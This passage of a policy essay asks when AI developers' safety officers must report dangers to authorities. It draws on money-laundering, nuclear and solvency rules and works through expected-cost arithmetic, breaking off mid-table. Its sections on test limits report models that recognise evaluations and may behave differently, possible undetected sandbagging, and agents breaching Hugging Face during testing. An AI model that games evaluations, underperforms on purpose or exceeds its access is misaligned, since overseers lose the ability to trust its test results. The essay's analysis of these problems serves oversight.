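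At AI developers, probably only the safety officer should have to warn management and hear its response before going to an authority. This is reasonable to ask of her because she has a protected position and a duty to follow up. A tester has neither, so he should be able to go straight to an authority.

### How long should the officer wait?

A simple calculation shows what a deadline depends on. Suppose a safety officer learns of a serious flaw in a model that the developer has already released. Each day the flaw remains, there is a 0.1% chance that someone exploits it and causes $1 billion in harm. An external report costs $20 million in disruption and investigation if it is needless because management would have fixed the flaw anyway. Management has a 50% chance of settling the matter within a week and a 70% chance within a month.

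The expected cost of waiting to the public is the daily chance of harm times the number of days times the size of the harm. The expected saving is the chance that management settles the matter times the cost of a needless report. A week's wait therefore costs 0.1% × 7 × $1,000 million, or $7 million, and saves 50% × $20 million, or $10 million.

| Daily chance of harm | Wait | Expected cost of waiting | Expected saving | Does waiting pay? |
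|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One week | $7 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | One month (30 days) | $30 million | $14 million | No |
| 1% | One week | $70 million | $10 million | No |

The extra three weeks add $23 million in expected harm but save only another $4 million, because managers who intend to fix a flaw often do so early. This favours a short deadline, even when management acts in good faith.

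The answer depends heavily on the daily chance of harm, which nobody knows. With these figures, waiting a week is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.14%, and no existing test can reliably distinguish 0.14% from 0.1%. An officer who is 95% sure the chance is 0.1%, but thinks it could otherwise be 1%, should report at once because her average estimate is 0.145%. Her uncertainty is a reason to report sooner, although a manager would probably present it as a reason for more tests.

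The calculation generously assumes that the authority would remove the danger as soon as it received a report. If the chance of that were only one in four, the cost of waiting a month would fall to $7.5 million, and waiting would be worthwhile. A weak authority therefore makes delay look reasonable, and a company could use that argument for years while nobody improved the authority. The calculation also assumes that the flaw stays in place for the whole wait, which overstates the cost if management fixes it sooner.

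Before a release, the danger of waiting may be small, because the public can't use the model yet. In the pathogen case, the release is three weeks away. But if the authority needs two of those weeks to repeat the test, the officer can give management only one. A rule could therefore set the deadline by counting back from the planned release and require the company to tell the officer if it moves the release earlier. A model can still do damage while the company is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached Hugging Face.

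### When the officer should not wait

Any fixed waiting period will sometimes be wrong, most clearly when danger is imminent. If serious harm could occur before the deadline, the officer should tell management and the authority at the same time. Management still needs to know immediately, because it can switch the model off. In a related exception, the EU directive protects people who go public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

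An officer could call almost any AI danger imminent, and a nervous one might always do so. She should therefore have to explain how the harm could happen within the waiting period. This may be easy if people outside the company are already using the model. If only a few employees can run it, she would need a reason to think that it could cause harm from inside the company or that someone was about to steal it.

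A safety officer should not warn management first if management is involved in the wrongdoing, for example if the chief executive ordered staff to alter a test result. Part 205 lets a lawyer skip management and go to the directors if she reasonably believes that reporting to the executives would be futile, and a safety officer should have the same option. If the directors also took part, or if the chief executive controls the board, the officer would need to go straight to the authority. A chief executive who merely supports the release does not count as involved, because otherwise the exception would cover nearly every dispute.

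If the officer has good reason to think a warning would lead someone to destroy the evidence, she should go to the authority first and let it decide when to tell the company. The authority could order the company to keep its records before anyone knew which ones mattered. The EU directive also lets people go public if an authority might itself conceal or destroy evidence, or is colluding with the wrongdoer.

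An AI developer can lose evidence without anyone acting dishonestly. Engineers may retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability and delete the old version, and then nobody can repeat the test. A rule could require the company to keep the model version, test logs and related messages from the moment it receives a warning. Staff would then need the third exception less often, because a manager who deleted the files would be committing a separate offence that is easier to prove.

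The officer will have to judge all three exceptions quickly and with incomplete information. She should write down her reasons when she decides to skip or shorten the wait, so that the authority can check them later. She may still be wrong, for example because the chief executive knew nothing about the altered test. If she could lose her legal protection for an honest mistake, she would have good reason never to use the exceptions, so she should lose that protection only if she reports in bad faith.

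## A personal duty to report to an authority

A personal duty to report applies to the safety officer regardless of what her company's managers and lawyers decide, and she can be penalized herself if she wrongly stays silent. Britain has two such duties in finance, one for officers who handle suspicions of money laundering and one for senior managers. The United States has one for people who run nuclear firms or their suppliers.

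| | UK money-laundering officer | UK senior manager in finance | US nuclear director or officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Knows or suspects money laundering, or has reasonable grounds to | Has information the regulator would reasonably expect to receive | Has information reasonably indicating a defect or breach linked to a substantial safety hazard |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | No fixed period | Two days after hearing the result of the company's evaluation |
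| Maximum penalty for silence | Five years in prison, a fine, or both | Unlimited fine and a ban from the industry | $372,240 a day, and criminal sanctions if wilful |
| Immunity | The report breaches no restriction on disclosure | No general immunity, but whistleblower law overrides gagging clauses | None in the rule; a separate statute forbids retaliation |

### When silence is a crime

British banks, accountants and some other businesses must appoint someone, usually called the money laundering reporting officer, to receive their staff's suspicions of money laundering. Section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* requires employees who suspect someone to tell this officer or the National Crime Agency (NCA). Employees who tell the officer have done their duty, and the officer must then decide whether to tell the NCA. Section 331 makes it a crime for the officer not to tell the NCA when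 they should have, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

An AI law could divide the work in the same way. The tester in the pathogen case would have to tell the safety officer about the result and would not be to blame if the officer then did nothing.

The threshold for suspicion is low. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of it. An officer in these businesses can commit the offence without suspecting anything if the facts gave reasonable grounds for suspicion. In other businesses, section 332 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* covers only officers who actually knew or suspected.

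The narrower legal test would suit AI better for now. Experts still disagree about how to interpret many tests for dangerous capabilities, and after a disaster a court could easily conclude that a borderline result had been alarming all along. But an officer could protect herself by not finding out, so the law would also have to require her to read the results that testers send her.

An officer who has a reasonable excuse for not reporting commits no offence, and the court must consider whether he followed any relevant guidance that the Treasury had approved. Few people have faced trial for failing to report under section 330, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS’ decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021). But prosecutors had by then announced that they could bring a charge even without enough evidence that anyone had planned or carried out money laundering.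 On the same principle, an AI safety officer could be charged for hiding a model's alarming result, even if the model later proved harmless. That would be fair for a deliberate cover-up, because the authority should have been able to judge the result for itself, but harsh on an officer who had misjudged a close case.

The British law does not require anyone to warn the person under suspicion before reporting them. Tipping off a customer about a report is usually an offence, because the customer could move the money. Warning an AI developer's managers is different because they can remove the danger themselves.

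### What the regulator would expect to know

The Senior Managers regime has covered British banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since the end of 2019. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for shared decisions. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a conduct rule requires them to disclose appropriately any information the regulators would reasonably expect to receive.

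This trigger can cover a danger that breaks no other rule. In the pathogen case, the research lead's doubts about the test would not end the duty, because a regulator would probably want to hear about a serious disagreement between the people who understand the model. The officer would not need to prove she was right before reporting.

Such a broad rule works best when people know what their regulator expects. Senior bankers deal with their supervisors regularly and can often ask them informally whether something matters. A new AI authority would have to build those relationships and publish examples of what it wants reported. Until then, a cautious officer might report almost everything.

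### The nuclear rule

The nuclear duty comes closest to AI safety because it concerns physical danger to the public. The current text of Part 21 of Title 10 of the US federal regulations, eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), places the duty on directors and on any "responsible officer", meaning someone with executive authority over the regulated activity. It defines a substantial safety hazard as a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety, so a faulty pump can be reportable before it has hurt anyone.

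Suppose a supplier records on 1 March that a batch of pumps does not meet its specification. It has 60 days, until 30 April, to work out whether the fault could create a substantial safety hazard. If it can't finish by then, it must send an interim report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If it concludes that the hazard is real, it has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who must then notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30. The NRC might first hear about the pumps ten weeks after the supplier recorded the fault.

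Ten weeks is too long for a company that releases a major model every few months, but the interim report is worth copying. A safety officer who was unsure about a result could tell the authority what she was checking and when she expected to finish, rather than having to choose between saying nothing and making an accusation.

The 60 days run from "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the first document that identifies the fault. This is a weakness, because a company that is slow to write things down gets more time. For an AI developer, the period should start when a tester first tells anyone about the result.

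A nuclear director can ask someone else to notify the NRC but remains responsible. He is excused if he actually knows that the NRC has already received written notice, but not if he only assumes that a colleague sent it. At an AI developer, the same rule would let the company's incident report satisfy the safety officer's duty, provided she had confirmed that the company had submitted it and that it described the danger that worried her.

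Directors and officers face the civil penalty only if they "knowingly and consciously" fail to notify, and the clause does not apply where the NRC's separate rules on deliberate misconduct do. NRC (2026) kept the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day, so failing to notify for a month could in theory cost more than $11 million.

The NRC has rarely acted on that threat. In 2011 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* found apparent defects in industry data that nobody had reported under the rule, and concluded that the NRC had to do more to align its implementation with the underlying statute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations*, an advocacy group's account, quotes the audit as finding no civil penalties for unreported defects in at least eight years. Some companies may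 have believed they had nothing to report, but an officer who had never heard of anyone paying the penalty would have little reason to fear it.

### Immunity for the person who must report

Without a release from confidentiality, an officer with a duty to report could be sued for reporting and fined for staying silent. Her employer would probably know about a report, while the authority might never discover that she had kept quiet, so silence would often be safer for her.

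Under section 337 of British money-laundering law, *Protected disclosures*, a qualifying report does not breach any restriction on disclosing information, "however imposed". A report qualifies if the information came to the person through work and gave them knowledge or suspicion of money laundering, or reasonable grounds for either. They must also report it to a police constable, a customs officer or their firm's nominated officer as soon as practicable.

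The government's explanatory notes to the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* describe this protection as "very wide". The protection also covers people who report voluntarily. The notes specifically mention that people whom the authorities ask for more information after they report are immune from confidentiality clauses in contracts and from the general law of confidence.

The tests for the duty and the immunity use almost the same words, so an officer who must report can be fairly confident that the law also protects her. In the United States, a safety officer could easily be required to report under one law but not protected under another, because her duty might cover dangerous models that break no law, while the trade secret immunity does not.

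Timing could cause a similar mismatch. If the safety officer's immunity depended on reporting as soon as practicable, the company might argue that she had lost it by spending a week warning management. A law that combines the two duties should therefore state that the warning period does not count as delay.

People who make reports can also be sued over the consequences. Jayesh Shah, a customer of HSBC's private bank, sued it for more than $300 million after it delayed several of his transfers while it sought permission from the authorities. The bank won in 2012, but only after a trial in which its reporting officer had to give evidence about his suspicions. Parliament later ruled out civil liability for this kind of report when made in good faith. An AI law would need a similar rule, because a delayed release could cost investors and customers far more than Shah claimed.

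Even so, there should be limits on what the safety officer may send and to whom. Her evidence in the pathogen case includes the model's answers, which could help someone make a weapon. Her immunity could depend on using a secure channel to a named authority, if that authority has one.

### Too many reports

A rational officer who can be punished for staying silent but not for reporting will report even weak suspicions. Advisers to British pension trustees reportedly did so under the 1995 pension rules, and money-laundering reporting officers do so on a much larger scale. The National Crime Agency received roughly 870,000 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2024, or nearly 3,500 per working day. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2019 that fear of personal criminal liability was one reason so many reports were of poor quality.

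Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose officers review 10,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. A careful officer reports 80% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones, while a nervous officer reports 95% and 20%.

| | Careful officer | Nervous officer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases reported | 80 | 95 |
| Safe cases reported | 495 | 1,980 |
| Total reports | 575 | 2,075 |
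| Share of reports that are right | 14% | under 5% |

The nervous officer sends 1,500 more reports than the careful officer but finds only 15 more dangers. Only 1% of the extra reports are right, so the authority would do just as well by picking cases at random. If the authority can investigate only 500 reports and cannot tell which are serious, it will find about 70 dangers among the careful officer's reports but about 23 among the nervous officer's.

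Előd Takáts (2011) analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a mathematical model of money-laundering enforcement. In the model, a bank sees signs that a transaction may be criminal but can't be certain, and it pays a fine if it fails to report a real case. As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. At the extreme, it reports every transaction, and the government can't tell from the reports where to look.

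Takáts recommended lower fines for failing to report and a fee for each report. The fee discourages banks from sending weak reports. Charging a safety officer money would be perverse, but the time needed to write a report could have a similar effect. She might have to explain how the danger could cause harm, how management responded and what evidence would change her mind. The form should take a day or two to complete, since a longer one would discourage serious reports as well.

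Over-reporting should be easier to manage in AI than in banking. There are few frontier developers, and they might produce 200 serious cases a year between them. With the same error rates, nervous officers would send about 42 reports, which a competent authority could check one by one. A 5% chance of a catastrophe would also be worth investigating. But the number of reports would grow quickly if the law covered every company that builds products on these models, or if officers had to report each unusual test result.

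### Officers who say nothing

An officer may also stay silent because the people she works with want her to. Jean Tirole (1986) modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to observe a worker. The supervisor may find evidence that he can hide but not fake, and the worker can reward him for hiding it. At a company, the reward could be a promotion, more staff or an easier life instead of a bribe.

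The owner can prevent this by making it more worthwhile for the supervisor to reveal the evidence than to accept the worker's offer, or by reducing what the worker gains from concealment. For a safety officer, the first remedy could be a reward for a justified report or a penalty for silence. The second would mean reducing executives' bonuses for meeting a release date, so that they have less reason to seek her silence.

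If penalties are the only deterrent, they may have to be very large. Suppose the officer would gain a promotion worth $2 million by staying silent and has a 10% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $20 million to deter her, and few people could pay that. If auditors and testers with their own route to the authority raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $4 million would be enough.

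This is compatible with Takáts's argument for lower fines because the two models concern different kinds of evidence. Tirole's supervisor has proof and cannot invent any, so punishing him for hiding it cannot produce false alarms. Takáts's bank has only a suspicion. An AI law could therefore punish an officer heavily for deleting or withholding a recorded test result, but lightly or not at all for misjudging an ambiguous one.

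Retaliation can silence an officer as effectively as rewards can. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a manager who threatens to punish anyone who informs on him. The manager never sees the report, only whether the authorities act. If they inspect the company after every report and at no other time, he can infer from an inspection that somebody has informed on him.

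Their solution is for the authorities to sometimes act without a report and sometimes not act on one, so that their actions reveal less. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 5% chance that a particular tester has gone to the authority. If the authority inspects only after reports, he will be certain that she reported when the inspectors arrive. If it also inspects 20% of the companies it has heard nothing about, his estimate will rise to only 21%, and if he punished her, he would most likely be punishing someone who had not reported.

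Ignoring some reports would protect informants further, but that is hard to justify when a report concerns a possible catastrophe. Random inspections provide much of the same protection without the risk of ignoring a serious report, though they take up the time of staff at companies where nothing is wrong.

An experiment gives some support to the general idea. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer about harassment by their managers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a portion of the "no" answers as "yes", so that a manager could never be sure what any one worker had said. Many more of these workers than the others reported harassment. The result may not hold for highly paid engineers, who may be friends with the people they accuse and own stock in the same company.

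This method protects testers better than it protects the safety officer. She has already warned management in writing, so the chief executive can probably guess who told the authority. Regular meetings between her and the authority would make a particular report less conspicuous, but she mainly needs protection that works when everyone knows she made the report.

Executives do try to identify informants. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a recent hire. British regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018, under the same regime that requires senior managers to tell regulators what the regulators would expect to know. Personal liability can therefore also protect people who speak up.

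### Should executives be personally liable?

An officer's duty to report does not make anyone liable for ignoring her report. In *No one is personally accountable for AI*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that the leaders of AI companies should be personally liable. Tsetis co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is calling for tougher rules on companies in which he has a stake. He argues that company fines are often small enough for executives to treat as an ordinary expense, while the executives can make billions from risky decisions. Drawing on his own experience, he adds that personal exposure makes leaders look for dangers that are not on any checklist and ensures that bad news reaches them early.

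Tsetis wants consequences for executives who release a system they know poses serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. A safety officer's written warning would help prove several of these cases.

American food law, which also covers supplements, goes further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he intended any harm. The principle suggests it would be sensible to hold an AI company's chief executive responsible for a release, and a safety officer who cannot stop it responsible only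 for failing to report her concerns.

It is unclear how far existing law reaches AI executives. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argues that authorities can already prosecute companies and their chief executives over dangerous products, according to Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"*. But the article also reports that courts have rarely ruled on harm from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

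Insurers have begun to consider who would pay. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Elszabadult AI-ügynökök, felelős vezérigazgatók?* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which Tim Rayner, of the insurance data company Verisk, traces responsibility for the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's chief executive. Others in the industry agreed that such claims were possible in principle but said they had no precedent. According to one lawyer, OpenAI's shareholders would have to prove that poor risk management had damaged the company. Such a lawsuit would not help victims outside the company, and if the directors' insurance covered the claim, the executive might lose little. For this reason, Britain's financial regulator forbids firms to insure people against its fines.

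The usual objection is that personal liability drives good people out of the job. This objection is more convincing for safety officers than for chief executives, who have large rewards to weigh against the risk. Compliance officers on Wall Street have made the same complaint for years, mostly citing surveys and anecdotes. Nobody has measured how many qualified people would refuse a safety post at an AI developer, but the pool of candidates is small.

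Candidates for safety posts might fear that they would take the blame while their chief executive went unpunished. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime, because he had helped to hide a 2016 data breach. He received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, although evidence at the trial indicated that he had known about the breach. Sullivan was convicted of a cover-up rather than an honest misjudgement, but his case could still worry candidates.

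A law could address much of this concern by limiting the officer's liability to deliberate concealment and making the company pay for her legal defence. It would also have to hold the chief executive liable for knowingly ignoring a serious warning. Otherwise, the officer would face the greatest personal risk despite having the least power over the release.

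## Measuring solvency, measuring AI safety, and what can trigger a report

An insurer has to act when its solvency ratio falls below 100%, whatever its managers think. AI safety has no comparable number. Estimates of AI risk can differ more than tenfold, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. But a duty to report can also depend on an event that people can record without measuring the risk, such as management overruling the safety officer's objection.

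### How insurers measure solvency

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets the EU's rules for insurers, known as Solvency II. Each insurer must have enough capital, roughly its assets minus its liabilities, to cover a capital requirement. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, defines this requirement as the capital's Value-at-Risk at 99.5% confidence over one year, which means the insurer's losses should exceed the requirement in only one year out of 200.

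An insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula or its own approved model. An insurer using its own model might simulate the next year 10,000 times and rank the results by loss. If the loss is above €500 million in exactly 50 simulations, or 0.5%, the requirement is about €500 million. An insurer with €600 million of capital then has a solvency ratio of 600/500, or 120%. If its capital falls to €475 million and the requirement stays the same, the ratio is 95%, and the insurer must tell its supervisor and plan how to recover. This duty applies whether the losses came from bad luck or reckless investment, so nobody has to show that the managers were dishonest or careless.

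The ratio depends heavily on estimates, though. Suppose this insurer has assets of €10.6 billion and estimates its liabilities at €10 billion. Raising that estimate by 1.25% would reduce its capital on paper by €125 million and its ratio from 120% to 95%. If the claims are due in twenty years, lowering the assumed interest rate by about 0.06 percentage points would have the same effect. The authorities publish the basic interest rates, which prevents some arguments, but the insurer must still estimate how long its customers will live and how many will cancel their policies.

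The requirement also depends partly on convention. The standard formula calculates an amount for each type of risk and combines them using correlation coefficients, which reflect how likely the risks are to cause losses together. Under the directive's Article 104, reproduced by Better Regulation, these coefficients must produce an overall requirement that meets the 99.5% standard. If two risks require €300 million each, a coefficient of 0.25 gives a combined requirement of √(300² + 300² + 2 × 0.25 × 300 × 300), or about €474 million. A coefficient of 0.5 gives about €520 million. An insurer with €500 million of capital would have a ratio of 105% in the first case and 96% in the second.

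The requirement omits some risks entirely. It covers only "quantifiable risks", and its operational risk category excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation. An insurer whose directors are about to agree to a ruinous takeover could therefore still report capital at 120% of the requirement.

Even so, the ratio works as a trigger because the method was settled before any dispute began. A chief executive who dislikes a result of 95% can question the assumptions, but only within published rules. Supervisors can also roughly check the standard against experience. Among 2,000 insurers with exactly the required capital, about ten a year should suffer a loss larger than their requirement. If fifty did every year, the method would clearly be too lenient. A single year like that wouldn't prove much, because one financial crisis could hurt many insurers at once.

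### Why AI safety has no such ratio

Insurers can express their losses in money, so they can add the losses from a flood to those from a fall in share prices. The harms from AI include deaths, stolen data and discrimination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these harms are hard to estimate at all. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

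Developers therefore often describe risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. When Anthropic released the earlier model Claude Opus 4.8, it rated this risk as "very low, but higher" than before its Mythos Preview model, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*. Readers can't tell from these ratings how much higher the risk is, or how many such increases would turn "very low" into "low".

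These ratings rest on arguments. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, lists several of the claims involved, including that testing found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. A safety officer who doubted the second claim could explain why, but she could not point to a figure that had crossed a threshold.

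Actuaries also have long records of deaths, fires and accidents. Ziosi and colleagues find that the relevant historical data do not exist for loss of control over an AI system. Even for smaller failures the record is incomplete, because reporting to public AI incident databases is voluntary and the databases do not work well together.

There is also no agreed limit on how much AI risk is acceptable. The limit for insurers is a political choice and not especially strict. An insurer that had exactly the required capital every year for twenty years would have nearly a 10% chance of losses exceeding that capital at some point. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit for AI, which treats a risk as unacceptable if it has at least a one-in-ten-million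 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No developer has to meet this limit.

In practice, developers set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers treat crossing a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a reason to add safeguards. Developers often leave no margin in case tests underestimate what a model can do.

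An insurer finds out how good its estimates were when customers make claims. An AI developer learns much less from a year without a disaster. Suppose an officer thinks a model is equally likely to carry a 5% annual risk of catastrophe or almost none. After one quiet year, she should still think there is a 49% chance that the higher figure is right, and after ten quiet years, a 37% chance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this kind of updating, which starts with experts' estimates and revises them as new evidence comes in. But quiet years provide little evidence, and developers will have replaced the model long before ten have passed. If the officer's warning leads the company to fix the model, nobody will know whether a disaster would have happened otherwise.

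### What clean test results can prove

Suppose a tester asks a model 300 dangerous questions and never gets a useful answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When a series of independent tests produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests.

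A 1% limit is not very reassuring for a popular product, because a million dangerous questions could still produce up to 10,000 useful answers. If each test takes an expert an hour, three million tests would take about 1,500 working years. Automated tests are much cheaper, but the grading software may be unable to determine whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one test. Malicious users also search for failures, as the tester in the pathogen case did by repeatedly rephrasing questions. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a model with a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

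It is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A single answer that would meaningfully help someone make a pathogen proves that the model can give one, whatever the failure rate. Confirming the sample limit from Buhl and colleagues through experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without an event of the kind the limit covers. An officer can therefore have good reason to warn management long before anyone can measure the risk.

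### Models that recognise a test

Some customers hide an illness when they apply for life insurance, but their deaths still appear in the insurer's claims, and measuring death rates does not change them. An AI model, however, may be able to tell when someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. It gave each model records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked it which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test session as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

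These scores are approximate. Every model tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, which suggests that writing style partly influenced the scores. Li and colleagues also prompted the models to consider whether they were looking at a test. They measured how well models can recognise a test and did not study whether models change their behaviour as a result.

The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies found that models refused more requests when their written reasoning mentioned a test, and that this inflated their safety scores. However, a crude request for bomb instructions may both look like a test and get refused, so this pattern does not prove that recognising the test caused the refusal.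 Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which directly altering the internal activity linked to recognising tests changed a model's safety-related behaviour, including how often it complied with harmful requests.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites research suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it still calls test awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", because observing behaviour only during tests can't rule out different behaviour elsewhere.

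A model may also know it is being tested without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments, but considered it likely that they sometimes knew. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes how Anthropic used another model to check 1,000 records of tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers then read the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. But in a passage quoted in the post, Anthropic added that subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected".

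The statistics above can be much weaker if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of the 300 clean results then provide information about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. More tests would help only if the tester knew what share the model had recognised. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may misbehave on the assumption that its actions have no consequences.

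Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested often enough to make the results unreliable. This left the developer's equivalent of a safety officer with neither a pass nor a fail.

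Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests, and researchers helped expose it by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The closest equivalent for AI is monitoring real use, but that mostly happens after release. Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of a test by altering its internal activity, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. That requires access to the model itself, which a safety officer could have but most outsiders do not.

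### Tests that models have outgrown

A test also stops being useful when the strongest models pass all of it. This is partly why Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated AI research was close. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its scores had roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule out the danger, so the company relied mainly on an employee survey and staff impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks.

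*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, which criticises that decision, reports that the survey covered only 16 people. In one experimental set-up, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up, against a threshold of 100. The staff may well have been right, since a model can excel at a short task and still be a poor researcher. But a company will find it hard to convince a sceptical outsider if it relied on test scores until they stopped being reassuring and then turned to its own employees' judgement.

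### The case for estimating the risk anyway

Some researchers think these problems make risk estimates more necessary. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of adding safeguards whenever a model reaches a capability threshold. They argue that because nobody has measured the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

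Their method estimates expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to twelve, and the success rate to 7%, the expected harm doubles to about $20 million, even though no single change looks large.

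Murray and colleagues built nine such models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to state espionage. They first estimated the harm without AI, and then how it would change as AI systems solved harder tasks in two sets of security tests. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected harm. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario.

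Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the rest, the researchers asked a language model to simulate five experts. Where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk based on human estimates could be more than ten times the simulated one.

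The human experts also disagreed. A few very high estimates pulled the average increase above the middle half of the results. Uncertainty generally grew as the researchers assumed more capable AI, the case in which a safety officer would most need a reliable answer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree and improve the estimates.

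This uncertainty is far too large for a solvency-style trigger. A tenfold error could turn an insurer's solvency ratio of 120% into 12% or 1,200%. Estimates based on test scores would also need new tests each time models became too capable for the old ones to measure.

Trout (2026) is more optimistic in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He argues that every new risk starts without a loss history and that AI systems are at least cheap to test. In the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude, but the latest government estimate, once in 20,000 years, did not. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he completed the underlying research before he joined it.

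The nuclear example shows that experts can make useful estimates without much data, especially when they will lose money if wrong. But the government's experts were also estimating a new risk, and their figure was 50 times lower. Nobody could have been sure at the time which estimate to trust. Reactors also change slowly and cannot detect when they are being inspected. Trout accepts that the speed of change in AI is a problem for insurers.

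A rough estimate could still be useful in a clear case. If the limit were a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and the most optimistic credible estimate were one in 10,000, even that estimate would be 100 times the limit, so the exact figure would hardly matter. Estimates can also narrow a dispute. In the pathogen case, the officer and the research lead might agree on how many people would misuse the model but disagree on whether a beginner could follow its instructions. They could then test that before the release date.

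### Triggers that need no risk number

A law could instead base the duty on something that people can observe or reasonably believe.

| Trigger | How clear it is | Easiest way to evade it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
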